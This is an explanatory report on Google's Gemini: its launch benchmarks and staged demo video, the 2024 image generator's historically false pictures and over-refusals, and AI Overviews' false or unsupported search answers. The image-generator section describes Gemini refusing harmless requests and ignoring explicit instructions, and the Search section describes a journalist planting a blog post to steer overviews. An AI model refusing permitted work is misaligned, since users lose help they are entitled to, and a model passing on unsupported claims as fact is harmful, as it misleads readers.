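# Hugh Langley's coverage of Gemini launches and their public controversies

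## Langley's reporting and the claims made at Gemini's launch

Hugh Langley covers Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for Business Insider. He was previously news editor of the technology site TechRadar. According to TechRadar, he has also written for The Telegraph, Gizmodo and the UK edition of WIRED. The Google beat has included Gemini, the company's family of AI models, since late 2023. The main facts about Gemini's launch come from Google's own documents and from other journalists, above all Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson, who looked into how Google made its demonstration video.

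### Bard and the three Gemini models

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions. Google earns most of its money from people who use its search engine, so ChatGPT clearly threatened its business. The Associated Press report *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) described how ChatGPT's success pressured Google into pushing out its own chatbot. Google released that chatbot, Bard, in 2023. By then OpenAI had moved on to a stronger model, GPT-4, which became Google's point of comparison for Gemini.

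Pichai and Hassabis (2023) presented that attempt in *Introducing Gemini* on December 6, 2023. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google described the new models as "multimodal", meaning that it had trained them on text, images, audio and video together. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the three sizes of version 1.0. Ultra was the largest and most capable. Pro was less capable but cheaper and faster, and its initial training took weeks and a fraction of Ultra's computing resources. Nano was small enough to run on a phone. Its two versions had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google trained both to imitate larger Gemini models.

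A company can support a claim about a new model with a benchmark score, a demonstration or a product. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and how informative the score is depends on how the company ran the test. In a demonstration, the company picks the examples. A product is the hardest of the three to stage because strangers can ask the model their own questions, including awkward ones. On launch day, Google had a different mix of the three for each size of Gemini.

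| Model | Benchmark score (MMLU, a general knowledge test) | Demonstration naming the model | Product open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | 90.04% | Sample answers in the technical report | None until 2024 |
| Pro | 79.13% | AlphaCode 2, a programming system built on a specially trained version | Bard, in English |
| Nano | 45.9% and 55.8% for its two versions | None in the technical report | Features on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone |

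The best scores therefore belonged to Ultra, the one model nobody outside Google could use. In *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, Sissie Hsiao (2023), the Google vice president in charge of Bard, promised Ultra for early the next year in a new service called Bard Advanced. Semafor reported in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* that Google was still running safety tests on Ultra. In a footnote to the launch-week version of the *Gemini* paper, Google promised more detail before Ultra's general release. A few days later, Fortune (2023) sensibly concluded that it was too early to say much about the benchmark wins over OpenAI because Ultra was unavailable.

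Bard users in the United States and 170 other places got Pro immediately. But ETCentric noted in *Google Announces the Launch of Gemini, Its Largest AI Model* (2023) that Bard could not yet use Gemini's ability to analyze images and sound, which was the whole subject of the demonstration video. Ultra reached the public in February 2024. Hsiao (2024) announced it as part of a service called Gemini Advanced and renamed Bard to Gemini in the same post. The chatbot had gained image generation a week earlier. The 2023 scores are all out of date now because Google's current generation is Gemini 4, which the company described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026.

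### The 90 percent score

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. Its creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8%. Google reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra and called it the first model to exceed the human expert score. Google listed GPT-4 at 87.29% in the same row of the results table.

A second pair of scores, directly beneath those figures, reverses the order, with 83.7% for Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4. The models were the same, but the testers prompted them differently. For the second pair, they used the "5-shot" method, which puts five sample questions and their answers before the real question and takes the model's reply. The first pair came from a procedure that Google proposed in the report and named uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

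A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The testers have the model produce 32 chains for each question, with some randomness so that the chains can end in different answers. If the share of chains that end in the most common answer reaches a set threshold, the testers use that answer. Otherwise, they discard all the chains and use the "greedy" answer, which is the reply the model rates most likely when it writes out no reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, 20 matching answers would be enough, but 15 would not. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions set aside for that purpose.

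An appendix to *Gemini* adds results for two simpler methods, greedy answering and a plain vote among the 32 chains. With the pairs in the main table, that makes four ways to compare the models.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote among 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
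| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 |

Ultra leads in one row of the four, the one Google put in its headline.

The appendix figures also show roughly where Ultra's extra points came from. Routing uses the majority vote when the chains agree and the greedy answer when they disagree. It scored 6 points higher than greedy answering alone (90.0 against 84.0), so written reasoning helped Ultra on questions where its chains agreed. It also scored 5 points higher than a plain vote (90.0 against 85.0), so Ultra did better without written reasoning where the chains disagreed. For GPT-4, a plain vote added about 3 points and routing added nothing further. The procedure therefore corrected a weakness that Ultra had and GPT-4 did not, at least on this test.

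None of this makes the 90% figure false. Google ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, printed the less flattering numbers in the same table, and explained the method in enough detail for others to object to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, spotted the catch from that table and wondered when a chatbot would offer such a procedure to its users. His complaint seems right, because someone typing a question into a chatbot in 2023 got one answer, not the result of a count over 32 answers. The claim about human experts is even weaker, since Ultra leads them by 0.24 points under one method and falls about 6 points short under the 5-shot method.

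Google's lead on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, depended less on the testing method. Google advertised a score of 62.4% for Ultra, more than 5 points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-4V. Ultra's score came from a vote among 32 answers, while GPT-4V's 56.8% came from a single attempt. When Ultra also had a single attempt, it scored 59.4%, which reduces its lead from 5.6 points to 2.6.

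Google's researchers reported that Ultra set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but a few pages later they also warned that results on one test, HellaSwag, depend on what is in a model's training data. Ultra first scored 87.8% on this test of common-sense sentence completion, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. After a hundred more training steps on web extracts matching the test's own training material, Ultra scored 96.0% with a slightly different prompt. The researchers called for better tests with no leaked questions.

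### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Far more people probably saw the video than read the appendix. It ran for almost six minutes on a split screen, with a presenter's hands and drawings on the left and Gemini's responses on the right. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* described the responses as seemingly live and the soundtrack as a conversation between a person and a synthetic voice. According to Laptop Mag's *Google's Gemini AI demo is too good to be true (literally)*, the model appeared to play a shell game, solve a dot-to-dot picture and comment on a drawing as someone made it, sometimes without being asked.

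The model had not processed video or audio. When Olson asked Google about the video, a spokesperson told her that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text." Science Surf's *The Goggle Gemini video a fake?* reproduces a TechCrunch passage that credits her as the first to report the discrepancy. The TechCrunch article is dated December 7, so the discrepancy was public within about a day of the launch.

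Google had already published much of the explanation. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a December 6 post on the company's developer blog, describes some of the prompting techniques behind the video. Its author, Alexander Chen, was a creative director at Google. The post is cheerful and reads mostly as a guide for developers, but it is also the best evidence of how much help the model received.

In the rock, paper, scissors example, Chen first gave Gemini photographs of single hand positions. It described the open hand correctly, interpreted the fist as someone knocking on a wooden door, and interpreted the two extended fingers as the number two. He then supplied all three pictures at once with a typed question about what he was doing and the words "Hint: it's a game." Gemini named the game. This was a real inference from images and fairly impressive in 2023, but a person had chosen the frames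 and told the model what kind of answer to look for.

The cup game took more preparation. Chen typed in that there were three cups in numbered positions, and devised a notation for the ball's place, such as "empty, empty, ball." He showed two swaps as still images and wrote out the correct result of each. He then had Gemini work out a swap of cups 1 and 3 for itself, which it got right. Chen wrote that it would not always do so, and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped. The model was continuing a worked pattern from labeled pictures, which is a different and easier task than following a ball by eye through a moving scene.

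For another scene, Chen gave the model the idea for a map game, in which a player points at the country that fits a clue. According to his post, he wrote the rules and played a sample round about Greenland before the model produced its first clue, about Australia. Kelley Drye, a law firm that follows advertising cases, listed creating games among the model's feats in the video.

Chen's post does not say which size of Gemini gave the answers, so viewers could not tell from it whether the video showed the model already in Bard or the one due the following year. Outside developers could not repeat the prompts that day either, since Chen wrote only that Google would "soon" open Gemini to them.

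Google's disclosures were spread across the video, its description and a linked post. DailyAI noted in *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) that text in the first seconds mentioned "showing it a series of images," but admitted to having missed it the first time. Kelley Drye also found a line at the start that said "Sequences shortened throughout," and a notice in the description that Google had reduced the delay before responses and shortened the outputs. Viewers had to click "more" to see that notice. The video showed a spoken conversation, while the typed prompts, hints and worked examples were in Chen's post, which was linked beside the notice.

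Assembly, carrying a report by Ars Technica, called Google's Gemini video deceptive and said Google had edited together successful responses, partly misrepresenting what the model could do. Some Google employees also criticized the video internally, according to reports by Bloomberg and The Information that The Decoder summarized.

Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and outputs were "real, shortened for brevity." He wrote that the video illustrated what products built on Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. Hsiao went further at a Fortune conference on December 11. Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023) reported that she called the video "completely real" but acknowledged that Google had shortened parts of it.

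Vinyals's defense addresses the charge that Gemini's answers were invented, and Chen's examples support him on that point. Laptop Mag's verdict that the interactions were "mostly fiction" goes too far if it means that Gemini could not produce such replies. But Olson objected that the video presented the interaction as a spoken conversation over live video, when Gemini had been given typed questions about photographs. Shortening does not account for that difference. The notice about reduced delay may have made the video more misleading. Pixel Envy's writer had read the notice and thought the video showed a real session that Google had sped up, as most people surely would.

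The National Advertising Division, a US body through which the advertising industry polices itself, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's responses to voice and video prompts, and their speed. On September 12, 2024, BBB National Programs announced in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) that Google had agreed to unlist the video, so it would no longer appear in searches, and not to post it on other channels. The division made no finding on whether the video had misled anyone, and no regulator or court settled the question. For compliance purposes, however, the division would treat the claims as if it had recommended dropping them. People can still watch the video alongside the blog post that explains how Google made it.

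## Why Gemini drew historically false images of people

Users wrote their own prompts for the image generator that Google added to its chatbot at the start of February 2024, so Google could not choose them as it had for its demonstration video. Within three weeks, users had generated images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and an Asian woman as a German soldier in 1943, and Google had stopped the chatbot from generating any images of people.

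Langley and his colleague Lara O'Reilly wrote about the episode in an article on how Google had become an ordinary place to work. *Google is starting to feel like any other business* (2024), a Business Insider newsletter sent on February 29, summarized the article, which described the trouble over Gemini as the latest example of how bureaucracy, aversion to risk and deference to Wall Street had become normal at a company that had long avoided them. A senior employee told them that the episode was "a PR nightmare for the company" and that staff were angry.

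Among their colleagues, Joshua Zitser wrote Business Insider's news report on the pause, *Google suspends Gemini from making AI images of people after a backlash*. Peter Kafka discussed whether left-leaning staff had too much influence on the company, and Alistair Barr examined a "wild theory" that Google had sabotaged Gemini on purpose to slow the adoption of generative AI. Any account of how the system came to draw such pictures has to rely on Google's own explanation, reporters' tests, users' screenshots and a few people who knew the company from inside.

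### From release to pause

SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) dates the chatbot's renaming to February 8. The next day, a Reddit user complained that Gemini would not generate people of the user's own ethnicity. The user had asked for a blonde-haired, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection*, which collects dated posts from the episode, describes the woman in Gemini's picture as not white. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, drew a white woman from the same prompt. The post gathered only about 660 upvotes in 12 days.

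The subject then moved to X, where Deedy Das, a former Google engineer, wrote on February 19 that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He had asked for images of women from Australia, America, Britain and Germany, and most of the women shown were not white. His post reached 4.1 million views. Another user's February 20 post about requesting an image of a pope reached 18 million.

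Google responded on Wednesday, February 21, when Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product management for Gemini, promised immediate improvements in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures, achievements of White people*. He said it was generally good that Gemini's pictures showed a wide range of people, because people around the world use the product, but conceded that "it's missing the mark here." On Thursday morning, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. By then, critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke," according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

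Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, apologized on Friday, February 23, and set out what Google thought had gone wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called this a "partial explanation," and it does leave out most of the mechanism.

### One request, from prompt to picture

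The German soldier is the best case to examine because the prompt is available. In *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate AI images of people*, Warren quoted it as "Can you generate an image of a 1943 German Soldier for me," followed by a request that it be an illustration. Gemini returned four pictures of soldiers of different races and both sexes. The Verge, where Warren is a senior correspondent, also described results for a German soldier from 1943 that appeared to show a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

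In *Google races to find a solution after AI generator Gemini misses the mark*, NPR's Bobby Allyn found that Google had blocked Nazi images, but that Gemini still produced one when asked for a "1940s German soldier." Allyn saw this as a case of the public using a product in ways its engineers had not expected. The result also suggests that the block depended more on the wording of a request than on its subject.

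Gemini's pictures of people came from Imagen 2, a separate model that turns text into images. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compared the chatbot to a manager who takes a request, adds an interpretation and sends the result to Imagen 2. Raghavan confirmed that the feature was built on Imagen 2 and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Tuning is further training or adjustment that changes how an already trained model responds. He did not mention that prompts were rewritten.

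Some of the best public evidence for the rewriting is in Gemini's replies. When it presented pictures of American revolutionaries and Oliver Cromwell's soldiers, Gemini described both groups as "diverse," a word that was not in the users' requests. Another user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined, then offered a text description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned," although the request in the screenshot mentioned none. Screenshots can leave out earlier messages, so this is not proof, but the obvious explanation is that Google's software had added words to the request before the model answered it. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* described the rewriting as fact and advertised a podcast interview in which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would discuss the reasons for it.

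It is less certain what the software added. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, suggested in The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous." She was guessing from outside, and Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. Allyn said more definitely that every image request carried a hidden instruction to make the pictures more diverse.

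By far the most detailed account is *Google's Culture of Fear*, by Mike Solana of Pirate Wires, a publication openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Unnamed people close to the project told Solana about a second, smaller language model that only rewrote image requests. They said Google had trained it with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of added parameters. A third model generated the training examples from a diversity instruction several pages long. In Solana's example, a request for an auto mechanic became requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American female mechanic and a Native American mechanic, each with some detail of clothing or pose. The image model then checked the new prompts against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those too.

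| Stage | The soldier request | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | An illustration of a 1943 German soldier | Documented: Warren reproduced the prompt |
| Safety block | The request gets through because it does not ask for a Nazi | Allyn's report on similar wording |
| Rewriting | Google's software adds ethnic or gender terms, perhaps "a Black German soldier" | Screenshots and Platformer's report support the rewriting; the added words are an inference from Mitchell's and Solana's examples |
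| Drawing | Imagen 2 draws the soldiers in the rewritten prompt | Google confirmed Imagen 2's role; the exact text it received is unknown |
| Result | Soldiers of several races and both sexes | Documented: published pictures |

If this reconstruction is right, Imagen 2 correctly drew the people described in the text it received. The mistake came a step earlier, when the software treated a request for a soldier in Hitler's army like a request for an auto mechanic. Raghavan also writes in his post that all large language models hallucinate, or present false statements as facts, but that seems irrelevant here. The false soldiers came from an adjustment that Google made deliberately, and a model that never hallucinated could have drawn them too.

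### False pictures and refusals

Raghavan said Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." He said the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He did not explain what had made it more cautious between the launch and the pause.

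The tuning to show a range of people affects what goes into a picture. It does no harm when a request leaves ethnicity open, but it makes the picture false when the request or the historical setting determines ethnicity. Excessive caution affects whether the system produces a picture at all. If it treats too many requests as sensitive, it refuses ordinary ones. Fixing one fault would not fix the other, since a system that became more careful about race and history might draw fewer false soldiers simply by refusing more often. Both outcomes occurred when reporters at The Verge requested a 1943 soldier. One could not get a picture on a desktop computer, while a colleague got the mixed set.

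People used the word "bias" for several different complaints. Historical inaccuracy is a conflict between a picture and known facts about the people or period in the request. Demographic bias is a tendency, across many requests, to favor some groups or leave others out when nothing in the requests calls for it. Over-refusal is turning down a harmless request that the product is supposed to handle. Raghavan gave the dog walker and the veterinarian below as examples of requests that should work.

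| Request | What a wrong picture would be | What a refusal would be |
|---|---|---|
| The US Founding Fathers | Historical inaccuracy, visible in a single picture | Arguably correct, since Google meant to prevent depictions of real people |
| Someone walking a dog | No single picture is wrong; demographic bias could show only over many | Over-refusal |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | A veterinarian who is not white, which ignores the user's instruction but contradicts no history | Over-refusal, and also demographic bias if the same request for a Black veterinarian succeeds |

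The Founding Fathers picture went against two of Google's aims. The men were white, and they were real people, whom Google had tuned the feature not to depict. Gemini declined to draw Fairchild's founders, citing "policy restrictions", so the rule worked at least some of the time.

When a user asks for a picture of a dog walker, it is hard to choose a standard for who should appear. The pictures could match the population of the United States, of the world or of Gemini's users, and a mix that looks fair by one measure will look skewed by another. Google answered that its users come from everywhere. Platformer added that a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking, so showing several different people makes it more likely that one of them suits the user.

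The veterinarian is the hardest of the three for Google to explain away, because Gemini only has to follow the instruction, without getting a historical fact right or choosing a detail the user left open. The Reddit user's request for a Scandinavian woman was of the same kind, and Gemini got it wrong two weeks before the apology.

### The dispute over political bias

Fortune (2024) reported that Musk called Google's AI "racist and sexist" and blamed Krawczyk by name. The New York Post put the story on its cover, and House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America." The statistician Nate Silver made a better argument in a post that Stratechery reproduced. He wrote that Gemini "is behaving exactly as instructed." Vikings and NHL players are ordinary requests for an image generator, so he asked how such a large company had approved a product with such predictable results.

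Other critics addressed more than the images. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, interviewed former employees who attributed the failure to a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. A letter to Google published by the Office of Senator Lummis also discussed Gemini's text answers and quoted an internal memo that called many of them "completely unacceptable."

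The case for some correction is also strong. Image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures and tend to exaggerate the stereotypes in them. The Verge pointed to an earlier Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white people. Platformer quoted a New York magazine account of Midjourney, an early image generator, which tended to produce a pouting, slightly sexualized white woman when given only the word "woman". In 2015, Google's photo app had labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Das told NPR that the push for diversity was meant to protect the company from another such scandal. Without the tuning, an image model would also have been biased, probably in a way that offended different people.

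OpenAI had used the same remedy before Google. The Australian Academy of the Humanities describes OpenAI's "prompt transformation," which added words such as "African," "Asian" or "Latin" to users' requests so that the faces would vary. Platformer's writer had seen DALL-E 3 edit prompts this way when OpenAI released it in ChatGPT. This weakens the idea that rewriting prompts was in itself a sign of Google's politics. It also weakens Google's excuses, because DALL-E gave the Reddit user an image of a white Scandinavian woman. One screenshot cannot establish how OpenAI's system behaved in general, but it suggests that a company could vary the people shown for open-ended requests and still follow specific ones.

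Mitchell made much the same point in TIME. She rejected the claim that AI ethics was to blame and argued that Google had applied ethics badly, with a "one size fits all" approach that ignored what users were trying to do. She wrote that developers should list a system's foreseeable uses before release, and that historical pictures are an obvious one. She guessed that the team had prepared for the embarrassment of too many white faces but had not thought enough about context. Google had fired Mitchell, and she did not hide her resentment. Still, her diagnosis fits Raghavan's, and she agrees with Silver on the most important point, that ordinary prompts could expose the fault.

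Hassabis gave a gentler account at a conference in Barcelona on February 26, where Carroll reported him calling the feature "well-intended" but applied "too bluntly" to historical figures. He also described the problem as one of the nuances of advanced AI. Albergotti (2024), in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, agreed that fine control over large and complex models is extremely difficult. This is true in general but only partly excuses Google, which had chosen to add the push for diversity. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was "solvable" with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do it in the time available.

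Raghavan admitted that Google meant Gemini to show a range of people. The evidence that Google meant to remove white people is much weaker. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six ordinary requests, including a teacher, an engineer and a handsome man, and Gemini produced white people for them. That result does not fit the claim, which Platformer took from Stratechery, that Gemini seemed to refuse every request to picture white men. People post failures and rarely post the pictures that came out fine, so the viral examples show that Gemini drew false images but not how often it did so.

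Still, whatever Google intended, Gemini was biased when it refused a request for a picture of a white person or drew someone of another race instead. The errors that made news went in the same direction as Google's correction. Solana's sources said the team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. If they were right, Google was reckless about a known fault, which is a serious charge but different from setting out to falsify history.

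### The return of images of people

Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) quoted Hassabis promising the feature again in the "next couple of weeks," but it took six months. In late August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again draw people, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Google first offered this as early access, in English, to Gemini Advanced subscribers and to business and enterprise customers. Other Gemini users got Imagen 3 in all languages but still could not generate images of people.

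Google has since been moving developers off Imagen. Its developer guide directs them to Gemini models nicknamed Nano Banana. In the guide's sample code, a program sends the words "An astronaut riding a horse" to a Gemini model, which returns the picture without a separate call to Imagen. The code also handles replies that contain no image. TechRadar's *Gemini* page lists Nano Banana 2.1 as a new version, which its reviewer found about evenly matched with ChatGPT's image generator.

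## Why AI Overviews gave false answers in Search

In February 2024, Gemini drew false pictures for people who opened the chatbot and asked for images. Three months later, Google began placing AI-written text above its ordinary search results, where people saw it without asking for it.

Langley wrote about Search shortly before the false answers appeared, in the April 2024 article *It's not just you: Reddit is taking over Google*. Prowly's journalist database entry *Hugh Langley* lists it among his Business Insider articles. An extract in beSpacific's *It's not just you* says website owners were worried because Google's generative AI search was close to general release and posts from Reddit, Quora and other forums were climbing the ordinary results. The web traffic company Semrush estimated that Reddit had over 132 million visitors in August 2023 and projected over 346 million for April 2024.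 In May, Google's AI repeated an old Reddit joke as cooking advice. The main accounts of that error and the others come from Google and from other reporters.

Liz Reid, Google's vice president for Search, announced the US release of AI Overviews on May 14. She wrote in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week, and that Google expected to reach over a billion by the end of the year. People had already used the feature billions of times in Search Labs, Google's opt-in program for experiments.

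The errors spread within days. *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) described an overview that recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Another listed Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, as a 2005 graduate of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* described one that suggested putting gasoline in spaghetti and another that counted only 17 white American presidents.

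### From a query to a summary

Google described how the feature works in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Its systems are supposed to show an overview only when AI can add something to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in the answer. Google's ranking systems then look for relevant, reliable pages, and a customized Gemini model writes a summary that draws on them, with links to supporting pages.

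AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, which means the model draws on web pages retrieved by search, while a chatbot without search relies on its training. Google argues that overviews therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other AI products might. That is a reasonable argument about made-up claims, but an overview can still be false if it accurately summarizes an inaccurate page.

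Google also promises that "top web results" back up its overviews, which readers might take to mean the links further down the same page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and found that nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The cited sites scored higher for credibility on average, at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for the first-page results. But about 40% of the citations had no credibility score, many of them to social platforms, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were all among the five most-cited sites.

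### Jokes, missing pages and invented claims

An AI Overview can go wrong in several ways. Google's systems can misinterpret the query, giving the speed of the cat to someone who wants the top speed of a Jaguar car. They can treat a joke or a forum post as serious advice. When they find little good material on a topic, which Google calls a "data void," they can rely on a poor page. The model can also invent a claim that its source pages do not support.

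Morris traced the glue answer to a joke in an 11-year-old Reddit post, which the overview repeated almost word for word. The model had not made the answer up, and the question, how to keep cheese on a pizza, was an ordinary one. Google's systems used the joke even though good material was available. Platformer pointed out that Google had handled such questions perfectly well before it added AI.

The rocks answer began with a data void, since hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks a person should eat. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, had published an article on the subject, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. Google's systems treated that copy as factual, and arguably also misinterpreted a nonsense query as a sincere question. The shortage of serious pages still seems the best explanation, because otherwise the systems would have had other pages to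 draw on.

In the Wisconsin example, the university had published an accurate page giving the graduation years of alumni who shared presidents' names, and the overview treated those alumni as the presidents themselves. Google would call this misinterpreting a page, but the overview still presented as fact a false statement that the source did not support. Google's claim that overviews rarely hallucinate is easier to defend if errors like this one do not count as hallucinations.

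Some of the worst answers came from faked screenshots. According to a second post by Reid, published on the Google blog later in May, Google never showed the overviews that circulated about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. Platformer agreed that many of the most viral screenshots were fake but thought this was "beside the point," since the real answers were bad enough to make the fakes believable. That is fair as a comment on Google's reputation, but the fakes matter a great deal to anyone trying to judge how often the feature failed.

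The glue and rocks answers are the safest examples to cite because Google acknowledged both, and Platformer's writer got the rocks answer himself. Reid advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves, but a harmless result doesn't prove the screenshot was fake. Google was removing bad overviews, and it can also write a new one each time someone repeats a query.

### Google's explanation and its evidence

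Reid attributed most errors to misread queries, misread language on web pages and a lack of good information. She wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively, including with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail), samples of typical queries and a portion of real search traffic, but that nothing was quite like having millions of people use it.

Google had by then made more than a dozen technical changes, and Reid described some of them:

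- Better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, and less use of satire and humor.
- Less use of forum posts and other user-written material where it could mislead.
- New limits on overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful.
- Further restrictions on when overviews appear for health questions.

The changes involving satire and forum posts closely match the rocks and glue errors. Nothing on the list would obviously stop the model from misreading an accurate page, as it did with the presidents.

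Reid also wrote that Google does not simply fix queries one at a time. A few days earlier, The Verge's *Google scrambles to manually remove weird AI answers in search* (2024) had reported that the company was racing to disable overviews by hand for specific searches. The two accounts are compatible, since Reid mentioned a separate process for removing answers that broke Google's policies. The early repairs were probably a mix of broader fixes and manual removals.

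Google's fixes did not work for every search. In June, Fortune (2024) relayed a report by The Verge that a search about how much glue to put on pizza still produced the glue advice. The overview now cited a Business Insider article about the fiasco, written by one of Langley's colleagues. Limiting forum posts could not prevent this, because the joke now also appeared on a news site. Fortune also reported an estimate from the marketing company BrightEdge that Google had cut the share of searches showing overviews from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said that BrightEdge had studied an unrepresentative set of queries.

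Google claimed that errors were rare, arguing in part that the failing queries were unusual. Reid also wrote that in the company's tests, overviews were about as accurate as "featured snippets," the extracts from web pages that Google already displayed above its links. But she gave no accuracy rate for either, so readers could not tell from the comparison how often overviews were wrong.

The other piece of evidence was that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This rate covers content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so even if it is exactly right, it is almost no help in judging accuracy. An overview that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening, for example, is false but doesn't violate the policy.

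The claim that the queries were unusual is partly true. Reid noted that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, which anyone could check on Google Trends, the company's public record of search interest. The claim is weaker for the queries about pizza and the religion of American presidents.

### Oumi's test of 4,326 searches

The New York Times published better evidence on accuracy in April 2026, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* At the Times's request, the AI startup Oumi tested the overviews with 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

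The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, each with a single answer. Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, captured the overview as an image, converted the image to text, and collected the passages the overview cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

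Oumi based its detailed Gemini 3 results on 1,609 overviews. It included an overview only if every citation linked to a specific passage that its software could find. Of these overviews, 9% gave a wrong answer, 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, and 39% were both correct and fully supported.

Support also seemed to get worse as accuracy improved. Oumi could compare the two models directly on 158 questions:

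| Overviews on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The Times reported the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Oumi's chart they are shares of all 158 overviews. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Both measures show an increase, though 158 questions is a small sample.

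An unsupported claim may well be true, but readers cannot confirm it by following the link, and few follow the link at all. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims themselves and found 11% unsupported, including 4% that the cited pages contradicted or disagreed about. Oumi found about a third unsupported. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi compared it with only the linked passages and the page titles and addresses. Webb concedes that Gemini may also use text outside those passages. Oumi's figure therefore measures how well the linked passages support an overview, and probably overstates how often the model had no basis for what it wrote.

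The mistakes in the Times article look similar to earlier ones. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986, and one of its three sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the correct list of members, which included him, but said there was no record of his induction. Like the Wisconsin error two years earlier, this was a false summary of a good page.

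Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, deliberately filled a data void by publishing a blog post about an imaginary hot dog contest for technology journalists, in which he ranked himself first. A day later, Google listed him as the leading competitor. The company replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do," much the same defense it had used when AI Overviews recommended eating rocks.

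### Google's objections

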